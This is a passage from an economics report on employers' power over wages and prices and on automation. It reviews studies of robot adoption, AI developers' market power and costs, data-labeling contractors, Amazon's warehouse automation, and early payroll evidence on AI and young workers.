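They found that the increase came mainly from large firms with high markdowns, which gained a greater share of economic activity. In their model, wider gaps in productivity between firms explain about 30 percent of the increase.

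### Temporary and permanent workers in Indian car plants

Indian carmakers hire many temporary workers through contractors. These workers have similar qualifications to permanent staff and do much the same jobs, but they earn less and cannot unionize. Luparello used 440 annual observations of vehicle and engine plants to estimate markdowns of 40 percent for temporary workers and 10 percent for permanent ones.

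The 10 percent figure comes from a version of Luparello's model in which unions bargain over pay. If plants instead set permanent workers' pay themselves, as they do for temporary workers, the estimated markdown is 30 percent at the start of the period and 20 percent at the end.

Over two decades, the industry's markup fell from about 2.5 to 1.7, because costs rose faster than prices. The markdown for temporary workers hardly changed. Luparello also finds that the labor share is more sensitive to an increase in power over wages than to an increase in power over prices, four times as sensitive for temporary workers and eight times for permanent workers.

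Under the general formula, a one percent rise in either the markup or MRPL/wage lowers the labor share by about one percent if technology stays the same. The larger effect of wage power therefore comes from this particular model of car production, in which plants can change their mix of inputs, and may not hold elsewhere.

The plants' power over wages also affects these workers' pay far more than it affects the plants' profits. Temporary workers' pay is about 1 percent of revenue, and permanent blue-collar workers' pay is about 2 percent. Paying the existing workforce its full marginal revenue product would cost the plants less than 1 percent of revenue but would raise temporary workers' pay by two-thirds.

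### Why the studies rank the two kinds of power differently

| Study | Firms | Markup | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroft and colleagues | American construction, 2001–2015 | 1.16 | 20% |
| Deb and colleagues | American manufacturing, farming, mining and headquarters, 1997–2016 | 1.69, rising to 2.2 | 27%, rising to 29% |
| Ren and Zhang | American listed companies, 1977–2019 | Stable | Nearly doubled |
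| Luparello | Indian vehicle and engine plants, 2000–2020 | 2.5, falling to 1.7 | 40% for temporary workers, 10% for permanent ones |

The studies disagree partly because they differ in what they measure. In construction, the markdown takes a somewhat larger part of the worker's output than the markup does, but this comparison shows how much power firms have, not whether it has grown. Deb et al. and Ren and Zhang both study changes over time in the United States, and their results do conflict.

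The studies conflict largely because they interpret a falling payroll share differently. Suppose the firm with revenue of 100 and materials costs of 50 cuts its payroll from 20 to 15. Under Deb and colleagues' method, the higher ratio of revenue to payroll implies fewer competitors, and most of the resulting market power appears as a higher markup. Under the production-function method, the markup is unchanged because materials still take half of revenue, and the markdown rises from 20 to 40 percent. But if machines have taken over a quarter of labor's contribution, the output elasticity of labor has fallen from 0.3 to 0.225, and neither kind of power has changed.

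The accounts are identical in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as a direct estimate of η or data on which tasks the machines do. The construction study is more convincing than the others about power over wages because its data show how much firms had to raise pay when they hired.

### Firms that can produce without workers

All four studies concern firms that still needed workers. In the construction model, equipment can replace some workers, but a firm still needs some workers to build anything. In the model of Deb and colleagues, labor is the only input. None of the four samples includes insurers like the one in the earlier examples.

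The estimates of η can still apply to a firm that starts using AI, as long as it still employs people and their alternatives have not changed. The finding that one kind of power weakens the effect of the other applies less well. When a builder cuts staff, it produces less, which raises its price and makes the remaining workers more valuable. A firm that can replace the lost work with AI keeps its output and price the same, so it doesn't have this reason to limit staff cuts.

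In the worked example without AI, halving η as Kroft and colleagues do lowers employment by 17 percent if the firm has power over its price and by 25 percent if it does not. Once the firm uses AI at a cost of 50, employment falls by 25 percent in both cases. Someone relying on the construction results would therefore underestimate how much an increase in monopsony power would hurt the workers who remain at a firm that uses AI.

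AI could make the markdown easier to measure. If a firm uses both people and AI for the same task, and the AI does it equally well, the cost of the AI equals the workers' marginal revenue product. A researcher could then compare that cost with the marginal worker's pay, without estimating the firm's production function. If the AI costs 50 and the worker is paid 35 for the same work, the markdown is 30 percent. This would work best for AI that the firm buys at a published price per task, because outsiders can less easily see the running cost of a system the firm built itself.

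## What robot adoption shows about employers who set wages

Factories have used industrial robots for decades, so economists can study what employers with power over wages do once machines can take over some of the work. In theory, such employers could automate either more or less than others. In the worked example, the firm replaces people who earn 40 with AI that costs 50, because each dismissal also lowers the pay of everyone who stays. But an employer that pays 40 to someone who adds 60 to its revenue makes a good profit on that person and might prefer to keep them.

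### Two models with opposite predictions

Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, predict more automation. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and the firm starts by automating the tasks where people have the smallest advantage over machines. It stops at the task where

output of a worker / output of a machine = w × (1 + 1/η) / R,

where w is the wage and R is the cost of renting a machine. As in the worked example, the firm compares machines with the marginal cost of labor, so it automates some tasks that people would do more cheaply.

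Employers with more power over wages therefore automate more, up to the limit of what machines can do. The effect on job losses is less certain. Suppose engineers find a way to automate one more task. If machines are so cheap that every firm already uses them wherever it can, every firm will automate the new task, and job losses can be larger where employers compete for workers. If machines cost more, firms that compete for workers will leave the task to people, and only firms with power over wages will automate it. In the paper's simulations, employers' power made job losses larger when the range of tasks that machines could do varied widely, and smaller when it hardly varied.

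Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, predicts less automation when employers face less competition for workers. In the model, before any firm sets wages, each firm decides whether to automate a job or advertise it. Suppose a worker would bring in 60, and a machine would leave a profit of 15 after its costs. An employer that can fill the job for 40 would keep 20, so it hires. If competition for workers raises the wage to 50, hiring would leave only 10, so the employer automates.

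Even so, Balmaceda finds that employers with power over wages automate too much. In the example, a person produces 60 and the machine produces 15, but the employer has to share the 60 with the worker and keeps all of the 15.

The order of decisions largely explains why the models disagree. In Balmaceda's model, an employer that has advertised a job can no longer give it to a machine, so competition can push the wage up to 60. If the employer could still use the machine, it would never pay more than 45, because the machine would be more profitable above that wage. Under strong competition, the wage would settle at 45, and a person would do the job unless they had a better alternative. An employer with power over wages would offer less than 45, so fewer people would accept and machines would do more of the work. Neither paper works out this case, but the example suggests that changing the order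 of decisions is enough to make Balmaceda's model predict the same result as Azar and colleagues' model.

The models also differ in how automating one job affects other workers' pay. In the model of Azar and colleagues, it lowers pay for the rest of the firm's staff. In Balmaceda's model, each job is independent of the others, but a firm that automates stops competing for workers, which lets other employers pay less. This makes hiring more profitable for them, so some firms may automate while identical firms keep hiring.

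### Taxing automation in Balmaceda's model

When the wage is 50, the employer in the example earns 15 from the machine and 10 from a person. A tax of 5 on the automated job would remove the machine's advantage and keep the person, who produces more than the machine, at work. If the machine produced more, there would be no reason for a tax in the model.

A tax on all technological capital works less well, because it also falls on the generative AI that helps people do their jobs. Workers with less of this AI produce less and earn less. If the tax reduces the profit from employing people more than it reduces the profit from using machines, it increases automation, and the best policy in the model is then a subsidy. For a real policy change of this kind, Balmaceda cites Kang, Lee and Quach (2024), who found that when South Korea reduced its tax credit for automation, firms invested less in automation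 and employed more people.

### Larger losses where few employers hire

Azar and colleagues tested their model on 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work. They measured employers' power with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of employers' shares of employment. The index is 1 if there is one employer and 0.25 if there are four of equal size. They calculated it for each industry in each zone in 1990, then averaged across the industries in each zone. The average was 0.22 for the zone at the 25th percentile, equivalent to between four and five employers of equal size, and 0.44 at the 75th percentile, equivalent to just over two.

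The researchers had no counts of robots in each zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure. They took growth in robots per worker in 19 industries in five European countries and applied it to the mix of industries each zone had in 1970. A zone where many people made cars in 1970 therefore counts as highly exposed if European carmakers later bought many robots. Using European data makes it less likely that local conditions in America drove both robot adoption and job losses.

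Between 1990 and 2015, one more robot per thousand workers lowered employment by about 2.3 percent on average. It lowered hourly wages by about 2.6 percent between 1990 and 2007. The paper's coefficients imply larger losses in zones with fewer employers:

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Index of 0.22 | Index of 0.44 | How much larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | −4.1% | −6.9% | 70% |
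| Manufacturing employment | −6.9% | −13.3% | 92% |
| Blue-collar employment | −7.4% | −11.8% | 60% |
| Hourly wages | −3.3% | −4.4% | 35% |

(The percentages are approximate, because the paper measures changes in logarithms. It gives the difference for total employment as about 60 percent.)

Both columns show larger losses than the national average because that average gives more weight to populous zones. The coefficients imply that the average American lived in a zone with an index of about 0.08, so the table describes places with unusually few employers.

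The difference between zones is statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. Raising the index by 0.1 adds about 1.3 percentage points to the employment loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.2.

### Fewer robot installers where few employers hire

Balmaceda studied the same 722 zones but asked whether each had any robot integrators in 2015. Integrators are companies that install, program and maintain robots. Zones where job vacancies were concentrated among fewer employers were less likely to have one. When concentration was one standard deviation higher, the probability was 5.1 or 7.5 percentage points lower, depending on the measure used.

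An integrator can serve factories in other zones and may choose its location for reasons unrelated to wages, such as being near many customers. With the measure that gives 7.5 points, controlling for population and other local characteristics removes about two-thirds of the original correlation. Other differences between large cities and small towns could explain some of the rest.

Balmaceda also compared 100 countries and found that those with larger markdowns, meaning a higher ratio of manufacturers' marginal revenue product to wages, imported fewer robots between 1996 and 2015. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with about 44 percent fewer robot imports per worker. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Balmaceda accounted for income per person and other national characteristics. It was close to zero among both rich and poor countries and clear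 only among middle-income ones. Poorer countries may simply have both larger markdowns and less money for robots.

### How employers can buy fewer robots while workers lose more

These findings are compatible because Balmaceda studies how many robots employers buy, while Azar and colleagues study how much workers lose for a given exposure to robots. A town with few employers could get fewer robots than a city, but each robot could still do more harm because people who lose their jobs there have fewer other places to work.

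In that case, the table understates the employment loss per robot in concentrated zones. If those zones installed 10 percent fewer robots than their exposure would predict, the loss per installed robot would be 88 percent larger than in the less concentrated zones, rather than 70 percent.

The larger losses therefore don't show that employers with more power automated more. Azar and colleagues found that robots raised unemployment by about the same amount everywhere, but in concentrated zones more people stopped looking for work. A shortage of other jobs explains this at least as well as extra automation does. To find out which model is right, researchers would need data on individual firms' robot purchases and on each firm's η beforehand.

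### How a threat to automate lowers pay

Robots could also lower pay at firms that never buy one. Leduc and Liu (2024) model a labor market in which firms and workers search for each other and bargain over pay. In their model, being able to automate gives firms a better outside option, which weakens workers' bargaining position and can hold back wage growth in a boom, when workers could normally ask for more.

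A simple bargaining formula shows how this works:

w = b + s × (y − b − f).

Here y is what the worker brings in, b is the worker's outside option, f is what the firm would earn by using a machine, and s is the worker's share of the gains from an agreement. Suppose y is 60, b is 20 and the two sides split the gains evenly. If the firm has no alternative, f is 0 and the wage is 40.

Now suppose a machine can do the same work for 50. The firm would earn 10 by using it, so the wage falls to 35. The firm still employs the worker because it earns 25 by doing so. If the machine's price falls to 40, the wage falls to 30, even though the firm hasn't bought a machine. The firm automates only when the machine costs less than 20, the worker's outside option.

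The threat has less effect if the machine might not work. If the firm thinks the machine has a 50% chance of working, the expected profit from trying it is 5 and the wage is 37.5 (ignoring the cost of a failed attempt).

In the worked example, where the firm posts one wage, AI that costs 50 also lowers pay from 40 to 35, but five people lose their jobs. A threat lowers pay without job losses, so employment data can help researchers tell whether pay fell because of a threat or because of actual adoption.

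### Evidence from German factories

*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) looked for this effect in German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018, using the production-function method described in the previous section. In the average plant, the marginal revenue product was 1.27 times the wage, so workers received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in, a markdown of 21 percent. In the median plant, they received 89 cents.

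Germany is a good place to study this question because few plants there had robots. Even in manufacturing, only about 7 percent of plants used them in 2018. Unions also cover fewer workers in the former East Germany than in the West, and many people in the East are reluctant to move away for work.

Byambasuren measured each German district's exposure to robots in the car industry, using robot purchases in six other European countries to isolate changes that did not originate in Germany. Exposure had almost no effect on markdowns for manufacturing workers as a whole. But for routine workers in eastern districts with low union coverage, one more robot per thousand workers raised the markdown, measured as the ratio of marginal revenue product to wage, by about 0.05. For routine workers starting at the national average, that would reduce their pay from 77 to 75 cents of each extra euro of revenue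 they generate. In districts with high union coverage, the estimates were about a tenth as large and not statistically significant.

The eastern result is fragile. It comes from one of 12 combinations of region, union coverage and type of work, and with that many estimates, one could stand out by chance. It loses statistical significance in some checks, for example when Byambasuren counts robots in all industries and allows for similar errors in districts with similar industries.

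It is also uncertain whether the threat of robots caused the effect on markdowns. Exposure to robots did not predict how many robots German firms installed, and Byambasuren takes this as evidence that the effect came from robots that firms might install later. But the data on installed robots start in 2014, and the effect appears mainly before 2009, so robots installed in those earlier years could have caused it.

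The data on jobs and pay also fit poorly with the idea that robots act only as a threat. At the plants studied, one more robot per thousand workers in the district reduced routine employment by about 2 percent, and the decline was concentrated in eastern districts with weak unions. Wages did not clearly fall. The markdown can widen without a pay cut if workers' estimated marginal revenue product rises, but under the production-function method, automation can also look like growing employer power over wages. Byambasuren allowed for robot exposure when estimating production and found similar markdowns, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

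### Who pays for the threat when unions bargain separately

Byambasuren also models a firm where only some workers face the threat. The firm bargains over wages and then decides by itself how many people to employ. If routine workers and other workers bargain through separate unions, a better outside option for the firm lowers routine workers' pay. This leaves more money for the firm to share with the other workers, whose pay rises.

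If all sides have equal bargaining strength, each extra euro that the firm could earn without its routine workers lowers their total pay by 67 cents. Other workers gain 33 cents and the firm gains 33 cents. If one union bargains for everyone and the gains are split equally three ways, each group of workers loses 33 cents and the firm gains 67 cents. Both cases assume that the firm's outside option improves by the same amount and that employment stays the same. In this example, routine workers therefore lose less under joint bargaining, but workers as a whole lose more.

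German unions sometimes represent particular occupations, so separate bargaining is plausible. But Byambasuren had no data on union coverage by type of worker, so he could not test this part of the model directly.

### Why well-paid jobs may go first

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) found that automation is concentrated in jobs where workers earn high rents, which makes wage losses larger.

Suppose two people could each earn 40 elsewhere. One's current job pays 40, and the other's pays 55 because of a union agreement. A machine that costs 50 would replace only the second person. The employer would save 5, but the worker would lose 15, so together they would be 10 worse off.

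Balmaceda writes that automation targets "low-rent jobs", meaning jobs that earn the employer little rent. A job that pays the worker well for what they produce leaves less for the employer, so Balmaceda's account and the earlier one both predict that firms will first automate jobs where pay is high relative to output. In the model of Azar and colleagues, firms also have a reason to automate underpaid work.

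### What happened to Dutch workers

The American and German studies infer exposure to robots from industry data. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, instead followed individual workers in the Netherlands and identified which firms imported robots between 2009 and 2020. Only 218 of about 47,000 firms adopted robots, but they were large and employed nearly 7 percent of the workers.

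Compared with similar firms, adopters produced about 15 percent more and used about 4 percent more hours of labor. The share of value added that went to workers fell by 4.6 percentage points. The effects differed between routine blue-collar workers, whose tasks robots can often do, and everyone else:

| Effect of the employer's adoption of robots | Routine blue-collar workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
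| Hourly pay, without adjusting for differences between individuals | −5.3% | +3.5% |
| Hourly pay of the same person | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Hours worked by the same person | −2.7% | −1.5% |
| Same person's chance of being employed | −0.8 points | +0.3 points |

The first row exaggerates the effect of robots because these firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots cannot do before they adopted robots. Following the same workers over time removes this difference. Routine workers' pay then falls by 0.8 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero, but it falls by a statistically significant 2.3 percent relative to colleagues at the same firm. The effects on employment were small, perhaps because Dutch law makes dismissals difficult.

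Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure employers' power over pay. If employers competed perfectly for workers, a firm could not pay its routine workers less just because it had bought robots, since they would leave for other employers. The fall in relative pay therefore suggests that adopters had some control over wages, though it could also mean that routine workers lost overtime pay or rents they had earned.

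Robots also affected people at rival firms without robots. When competitors' adoption was one standard deviation higher, these firms used about 6 percent fewer hours of labor. Their workers in jobs that robots cannot do earned about 3 percent more, probably because robot-adopting firms were trying to hire similar people. Routine workers fell behind their colleagues at these firms too. So an employer's automation can change pay at other firms, and studies limited to firms with robots would miss this effect.

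### How much of this applies to AI in offices

The robot studies mostly cover factory work before 2020, so they are better evidence of how employers respond to machines than of how many office jobs AI will replace. The Dutch results suggest that workers whose tasks a machine can do will fall behind colleagues who do other tasks. But if AI can do most of an office's work, fewer workers will have tasks that let them gain from it.

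Office workers might also start from a weaker position than routine manufacturing workers. Byambasuren estimates that German manufacturing workers in nonroutine cognitive jobs, the category closest to office work, received 62 cents of each extra euro they brought in, compared with 77 cents for routine workers. This larger markdown makes replacing them more attractive in the model of Azar and colleagues, but makes keeping them more profitable in Balmaceda's model.

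Which prediction applies may depend on how a company buys AI. A robot production line requires a large investment and long planning, so the company must commit before it knows what future workers will cost. An insurer that pays for AI by the call can move calls between software and staff whenever wages change. The insurer's situation is closer to the model of Azar and colleagues, and to the worked example, in which employers' power over wages leads to more automation. If the insurer instead closes its call center and rebuilds the business around AI, its choice looks more like the one in Balmaceda's model.

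AI's low setup costs could also let many more firms credibly threaten to automate. Few German plants had robots even in 2018, whereas a small office can try an AI system without rebuilding anything. Bargaining theory predicts that a credible threat would lower pay wherever AI could plausibly do the work, including at firms that never adopt it. The German evidence is too fragile to support an estimate of how much pay would fall.

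The effects of having few local employers may carry over less directly from robots to AI, because many office workers live in cities with many employers, where the American study implies smaller losses. But living in a large city would protect them less if many employers there adopted the same AI at once.

Research on robot adoption provides even less evidence about what happens when an employer also has power over its prices. Azar and colleagues assume competitive product markets, as does Balmaceda. The Dutch study shows that workers' share of value added fell at firms with robots, but not how much of the savings customers received through lower prices.

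## What AI companies and their large users sell, and whom they hire

AI developers have some power over their prices, but they employ few of the people whose work their systems do. Amazon resembles the firm in the worked example more than any AI developer does, because it has a large share of online sales and employs more than a million people in the United States, many of them in jobs it is trying to automate.

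### A few developers and their suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn 89 percent of the revenue of AI startups, according to a headline figure in The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. That figure overstates their share of the whole AI market because it excludes Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI but are not startups.

A late 2025 survey of 495 American business buyers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.28, the same concentration as a market with between three and four firms of equal size. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer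 or its partners. But large shares of this market have not been secure, since OpenAI's fell from half in 2023 to 27 percent in late 2025.

New developers face high costs. A typical one-gigawatt data center requires $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning the data center, and much of that money goes to chip designers with pricing power of their own. Nvidia, the largest of them, reported a gross margin of 73.4 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which means its customers paid almost four times what the products cost to make, excluding research costs. Developers add their own markup to a cost that already includes Nvidia's markup, which is the double marginalization described earlier.

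AI developers also pay large sums to cloud companies. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, according to press reports of its accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### What Anthropic's accounts reveal about its markup

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that revenue was 1.72 times this spending, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter.

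The ratio of 1.72 includes the cost of computing used to build new models, so it is not a markup. If half the computing went into new models, revenue would be 3.4 times the computing cost of serving customers. But Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing that cost more than usual. If the company needed that capacity to serve its last few customers, its markup on them was smaller than average. The accounts suggest that Anthropic charges well above its running cost on average, but they don't show how far its price exceeds marginal cost.

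A developer with an operating margin of 11 percent can still have a much larger markup over marginal cost. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer that charged only its marginal cost could never recover the training expense.

Large customers can limit the markup by threatening to switch. More than 1,000 of Anthropic's customers have contracts worth over $1 million a year, and businesses account for 80 percent of its revenue, according to PitchBook (2026). These customers have more reason than individuals to test rival models and negotiate discounts.

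### How long a developer can stay ahead of free models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so any company with suitable servers can sell access to it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days earlier a publicly sold closed model had reached the same score as an open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

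The lag has not clearly shrunk since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release that year, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Mozilla, which develops open software and favors open models, is more optimistic. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's longer series gives reason to doubt that the rates will last.

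Open models limit what developers can charge for work that open models also do well. In the worked example with competing buyers, a developer whose AI costs 50 to run charges 55. If a hosting company can do the same work for 52 with an open model, the developer can charge no more than 52. The wage falls to 52 too, because these workers compete with the AI.

Developers keep more price power over work that open models can't yet do. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, since closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla finds that the best open model scores three points below the closed leader and costs 60 percent as much. If customers regarded the two as equivalent, few would pay the higher price. (Some may be paying for reliability or for a supplier they trust with their data.)

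The public lag may also understate the advantage of a developer that uses its own AI, because Raschka compares only models on public sale and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Such a developer could sell finished work made with a better model than any its rivals could buy.

### Why falling prices do not prove competition

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and others of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two mathematics tests.

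A monopolist would also lower its price if its costs fell. In the worked example, if the developer's running cost falls from 50 to 40, its best price falls from 55 to 50. Customers pay less, but the markup rises from 1.10 to 1.25. Close substitutes are therefore better evidence of competition than the fall in prices.

The rapid fall means that a developer's old model soon loses its value. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that open models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, and concludes that a company could hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. The company has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

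### Developers that compete with their own customers

AI companies can also sell finished products. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and sells access to its models to Cursor, which makes a competing tool. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another maker of programming tools.

Suppose a toolmaker pays a developer 55 for AI that costs 50 to run, and spends another 10 on its own software. It has to charge at least 65 to cover its costs. The developer can make the same tool for 60, so it could charge 64 and take the toolmaker's customers. But it would earn 4 on each sale, less than the 5 it earned by selling access. Undercutting a business that buys its AI is more profitable for a developer only if it brings other benefits, such as more sales, useful data or the chance to raise prices later.

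An AI developer that entered insurance and used AI to answer the phones would employ no call handlers. But it could drive out some insurers that do, leaving call handlers with fewer employers to choose from and giving the remaining insurers more bargaining power over them.

### Developers' own staff

AI developers employ few people relative to their revenue. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that annual revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

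Anthropic's revenue per employee is an average that also has to pay for computing. An employee's marginal revenue product could be far lower, so employees do not necessarily receive only a tiny part of what they add. But the high average suggests that developers have little to gain from holding down their own staff's pay. If the average employee cost $1 million a year, payroll would take 7 percent of revenue at Anthropic, and cutting pay by a tenth would save less than 1 percent of revenue. Computing took about 59 percent of revenue in the third quarter.

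AI developers have also competed intensely for leading researchers, and Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth $100 million or more in 2025. Such offers are little guide to developers' power over their other employees.

### The data workers whom contractors hire

Developers also depend on people who write examples, label data and rate answers, usually as employees of a contractor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 of these workers in the United States with 15 interviews. Among those surveyed, median reported pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance.

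Their effective pay may be lower, because 66 percent spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. A worker who is paid for 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits three more hours unpaid earns $13.59 per hour at the computer. With eight unpaid hours, the worker earns $11.76 per hour.

The sample is small, and workers with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey. The pay figures also don't measure monopsony power, since pay can be low because the work adds little to revenue or because many people can do it. The Mechanical Turk experiment measured that power, but only for one short task.

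When a developer hires workers through a contractor, both companies can hold down the wage. Suppose an hour of labeling is worth $40 to the developer, but the developer is such an important customer that the contractor accepts $25. If the contractor's η is 1.5 and it has no other costs, it pays the worker $15. The worker receives 37.5 percent of what the work is worth to the developer, but a study of contractors alone would measure only the contractor's 40 percent markdown.

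Of the workers surveyed, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. If they are right, their work gives the companies that buy it a better alternative to hiring them.

### Amazon's plans for its warehouses

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75 percent of the company's operations. According to internal documents, executives had told the board that they hoped to avoid adding to the American workforce even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Without the automation, Amazon would have to hire more than 600,000 additional people. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the views of one team.

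If Amazon has to raise everyone's pay to attract more workers, it has the same extra reason to automate as the firm in the worked example. Some evidence suggests that it cannot hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. According to an internal memo, parts of which the news site Recode published in 2022, Amazon could run out of available warehouse workers in the United States by 2024. An employer with a very high η would not face this shortage. But Amazon's high staff turnover also contributed to it, because the company keeps needing people who have not already worked there and left.

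How much power this gives Amazon depends on what other jobs warehouse workers would take. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated that Amazon employed 36 percent of American warehouse workers in 2022. If a local market had the same share and a labor supply elasticity of 0.5, the simple model would give Amazon an η of 1.4 and a wage of 58 percent of the marginal revenue product. If warehouse workers can move as easily to stores and restaurants, and Amazon has 10 percent of all those jobs, η is 5 and the wage is 83 percent. Amazon's share also varies greatly between towns.

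### What Amazon does to pay at other employers

The Economist found in 2018 that warehouse workers' pay fell by about 3 percent on average after Amazon opened a warehouse nearby. That same year, Jones and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions, found that an Amazon warehouse increased warehouse jobs in its county by about 30 percent but did not increase total employment. A new warehouse can lower average pay simply by adding many entry-level jobs, so neither result establishes that Amazon used monopsony power.

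When Amazon raised its minimum pay to $15 an hour in October 2018, other employers raised their pay too. Derenoncourt and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages*, used job advertisements to compare places where the policy raised Amazon's pay by different amounts. For each 10 percent increase at Amazon, other employers in the same commuting zone raised their advertised pay by 2 to 3 percent.

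This shows that Amazon's decisions affect people who work elsewhere. The study covered only a pay increase, but if the effect runs in reverse, automation that slowed pay growth at Amazon would also slow it at nearby employers. New Jersey's lawsuit against Amazon may produce better information about the company's position as an employer.

Amazon handles roughly 40 percent of American online retail, but most shopping still happens in stores. According to the internal documents, automation would save about 30 cents an item by 2027. Under full competition, customers would eventually receive all 30 cents. A seller that has power over its price and faces straight-line demand, as in the worked example, would pass on 15 cents. No public figures yet show how Amazon will divide the savings with its customers.

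### Payroll records for young workers

Payroll records offer evidence that some hiring has already slowed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and were largely absent where they use it to help with tasks.

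Critics object that the decline coincided with a sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and with cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm and month, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm equally, and found similar results when they excluded technology companies. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, whether or not it uses AI. The decline also began when ChatGPT had only just become available, which is early for such a large effect.

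Other data show less disruption. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys on AI use to Danish administrative records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. The records predate the much more capable AI of 2026.

*AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026), a newer analysis from the European Central Bank (ECB), covers all age groups and compares occupations where AI is more and less likely to replace people. According to a version republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the risk of replacement has affected job growth but has had no significant effect on wage growth since 2019.

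The payroll study likewise found little change in pay. Employers that used monopsony power as in the worked example would lower pay as they hired fewer people. If η is 2, a firm that cuts its workforce by 13 percent while other firms do not can lower its wage by about 6.5 percent. Pay may have changed little because firms are reluctant to offer beginners less than last year's recruits received, or because they are hiring better-qualified beginners at the same pay. So far, though, the evidence for fewer jobs in exposed occupations is clearer than the evidence for lower wages.

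### Falling demand for labor or growing employer power

Some writers already blame employers' power for the weak pay of software developers. The Sling's *Microsoft Says AI Has Boosted Worker Productivity. Their Pay Doesn’t Reflect It* cites a study in which AI tools raised developers' productivity by 26 percent. But after inflation, median pay fell by 5.9 percent for computer programmers between 2022 and 2024, and by 2.2 percent for software engineers at the largest technology companies. Microsoft cut 36,000 jobs from 2023 onward while its profits rose. The article suggests that Microsoft is keeping the gains because its developers cannot find better jobs elsewhere.

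However, pay might have risen little even under perfect competition. If each worker in the fully competitive version of the worked example produces 26 percent more, the wage rises only from 60 to 61. The price falls from 60 to 48, so customers receive most of the gain.

Job cuts and rising profits aren't conclusive either. The table compares two cases from the worked example. In the first, the firm with both powers gets AI at a cost of 50. In the second, it gets no AI, but its η halves at the existing wage and workforce.

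| | Before | AI at 50 | η halves, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Wage | 40 | 35 | 33.3 |
| Profit | 800 | 850 | 833 |
| Marginal revenue product of labor | 60 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Markdown | 33% | 30% | 50% |
| Output | 20 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Price | 80 | 75 | 83.3 |

Whether a firm adopts AI or gains more power over wages, it employs fewer people, pays them less and earns more. AI also raises output and lowers the price, while greater power over wages does the opposite. The Sling's figures cover only employment, pay and profit, so they fit either explanation. They also fit an ordinary slump in demand for programmers, since job advertisements for software developers began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

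### The European Central Bank on bargaining power

AI's potential to replace some kinds of workers could also weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labor's share of income. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, gave this warning in Dublin in October 2026, according to a Reuters report summarized in WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026).

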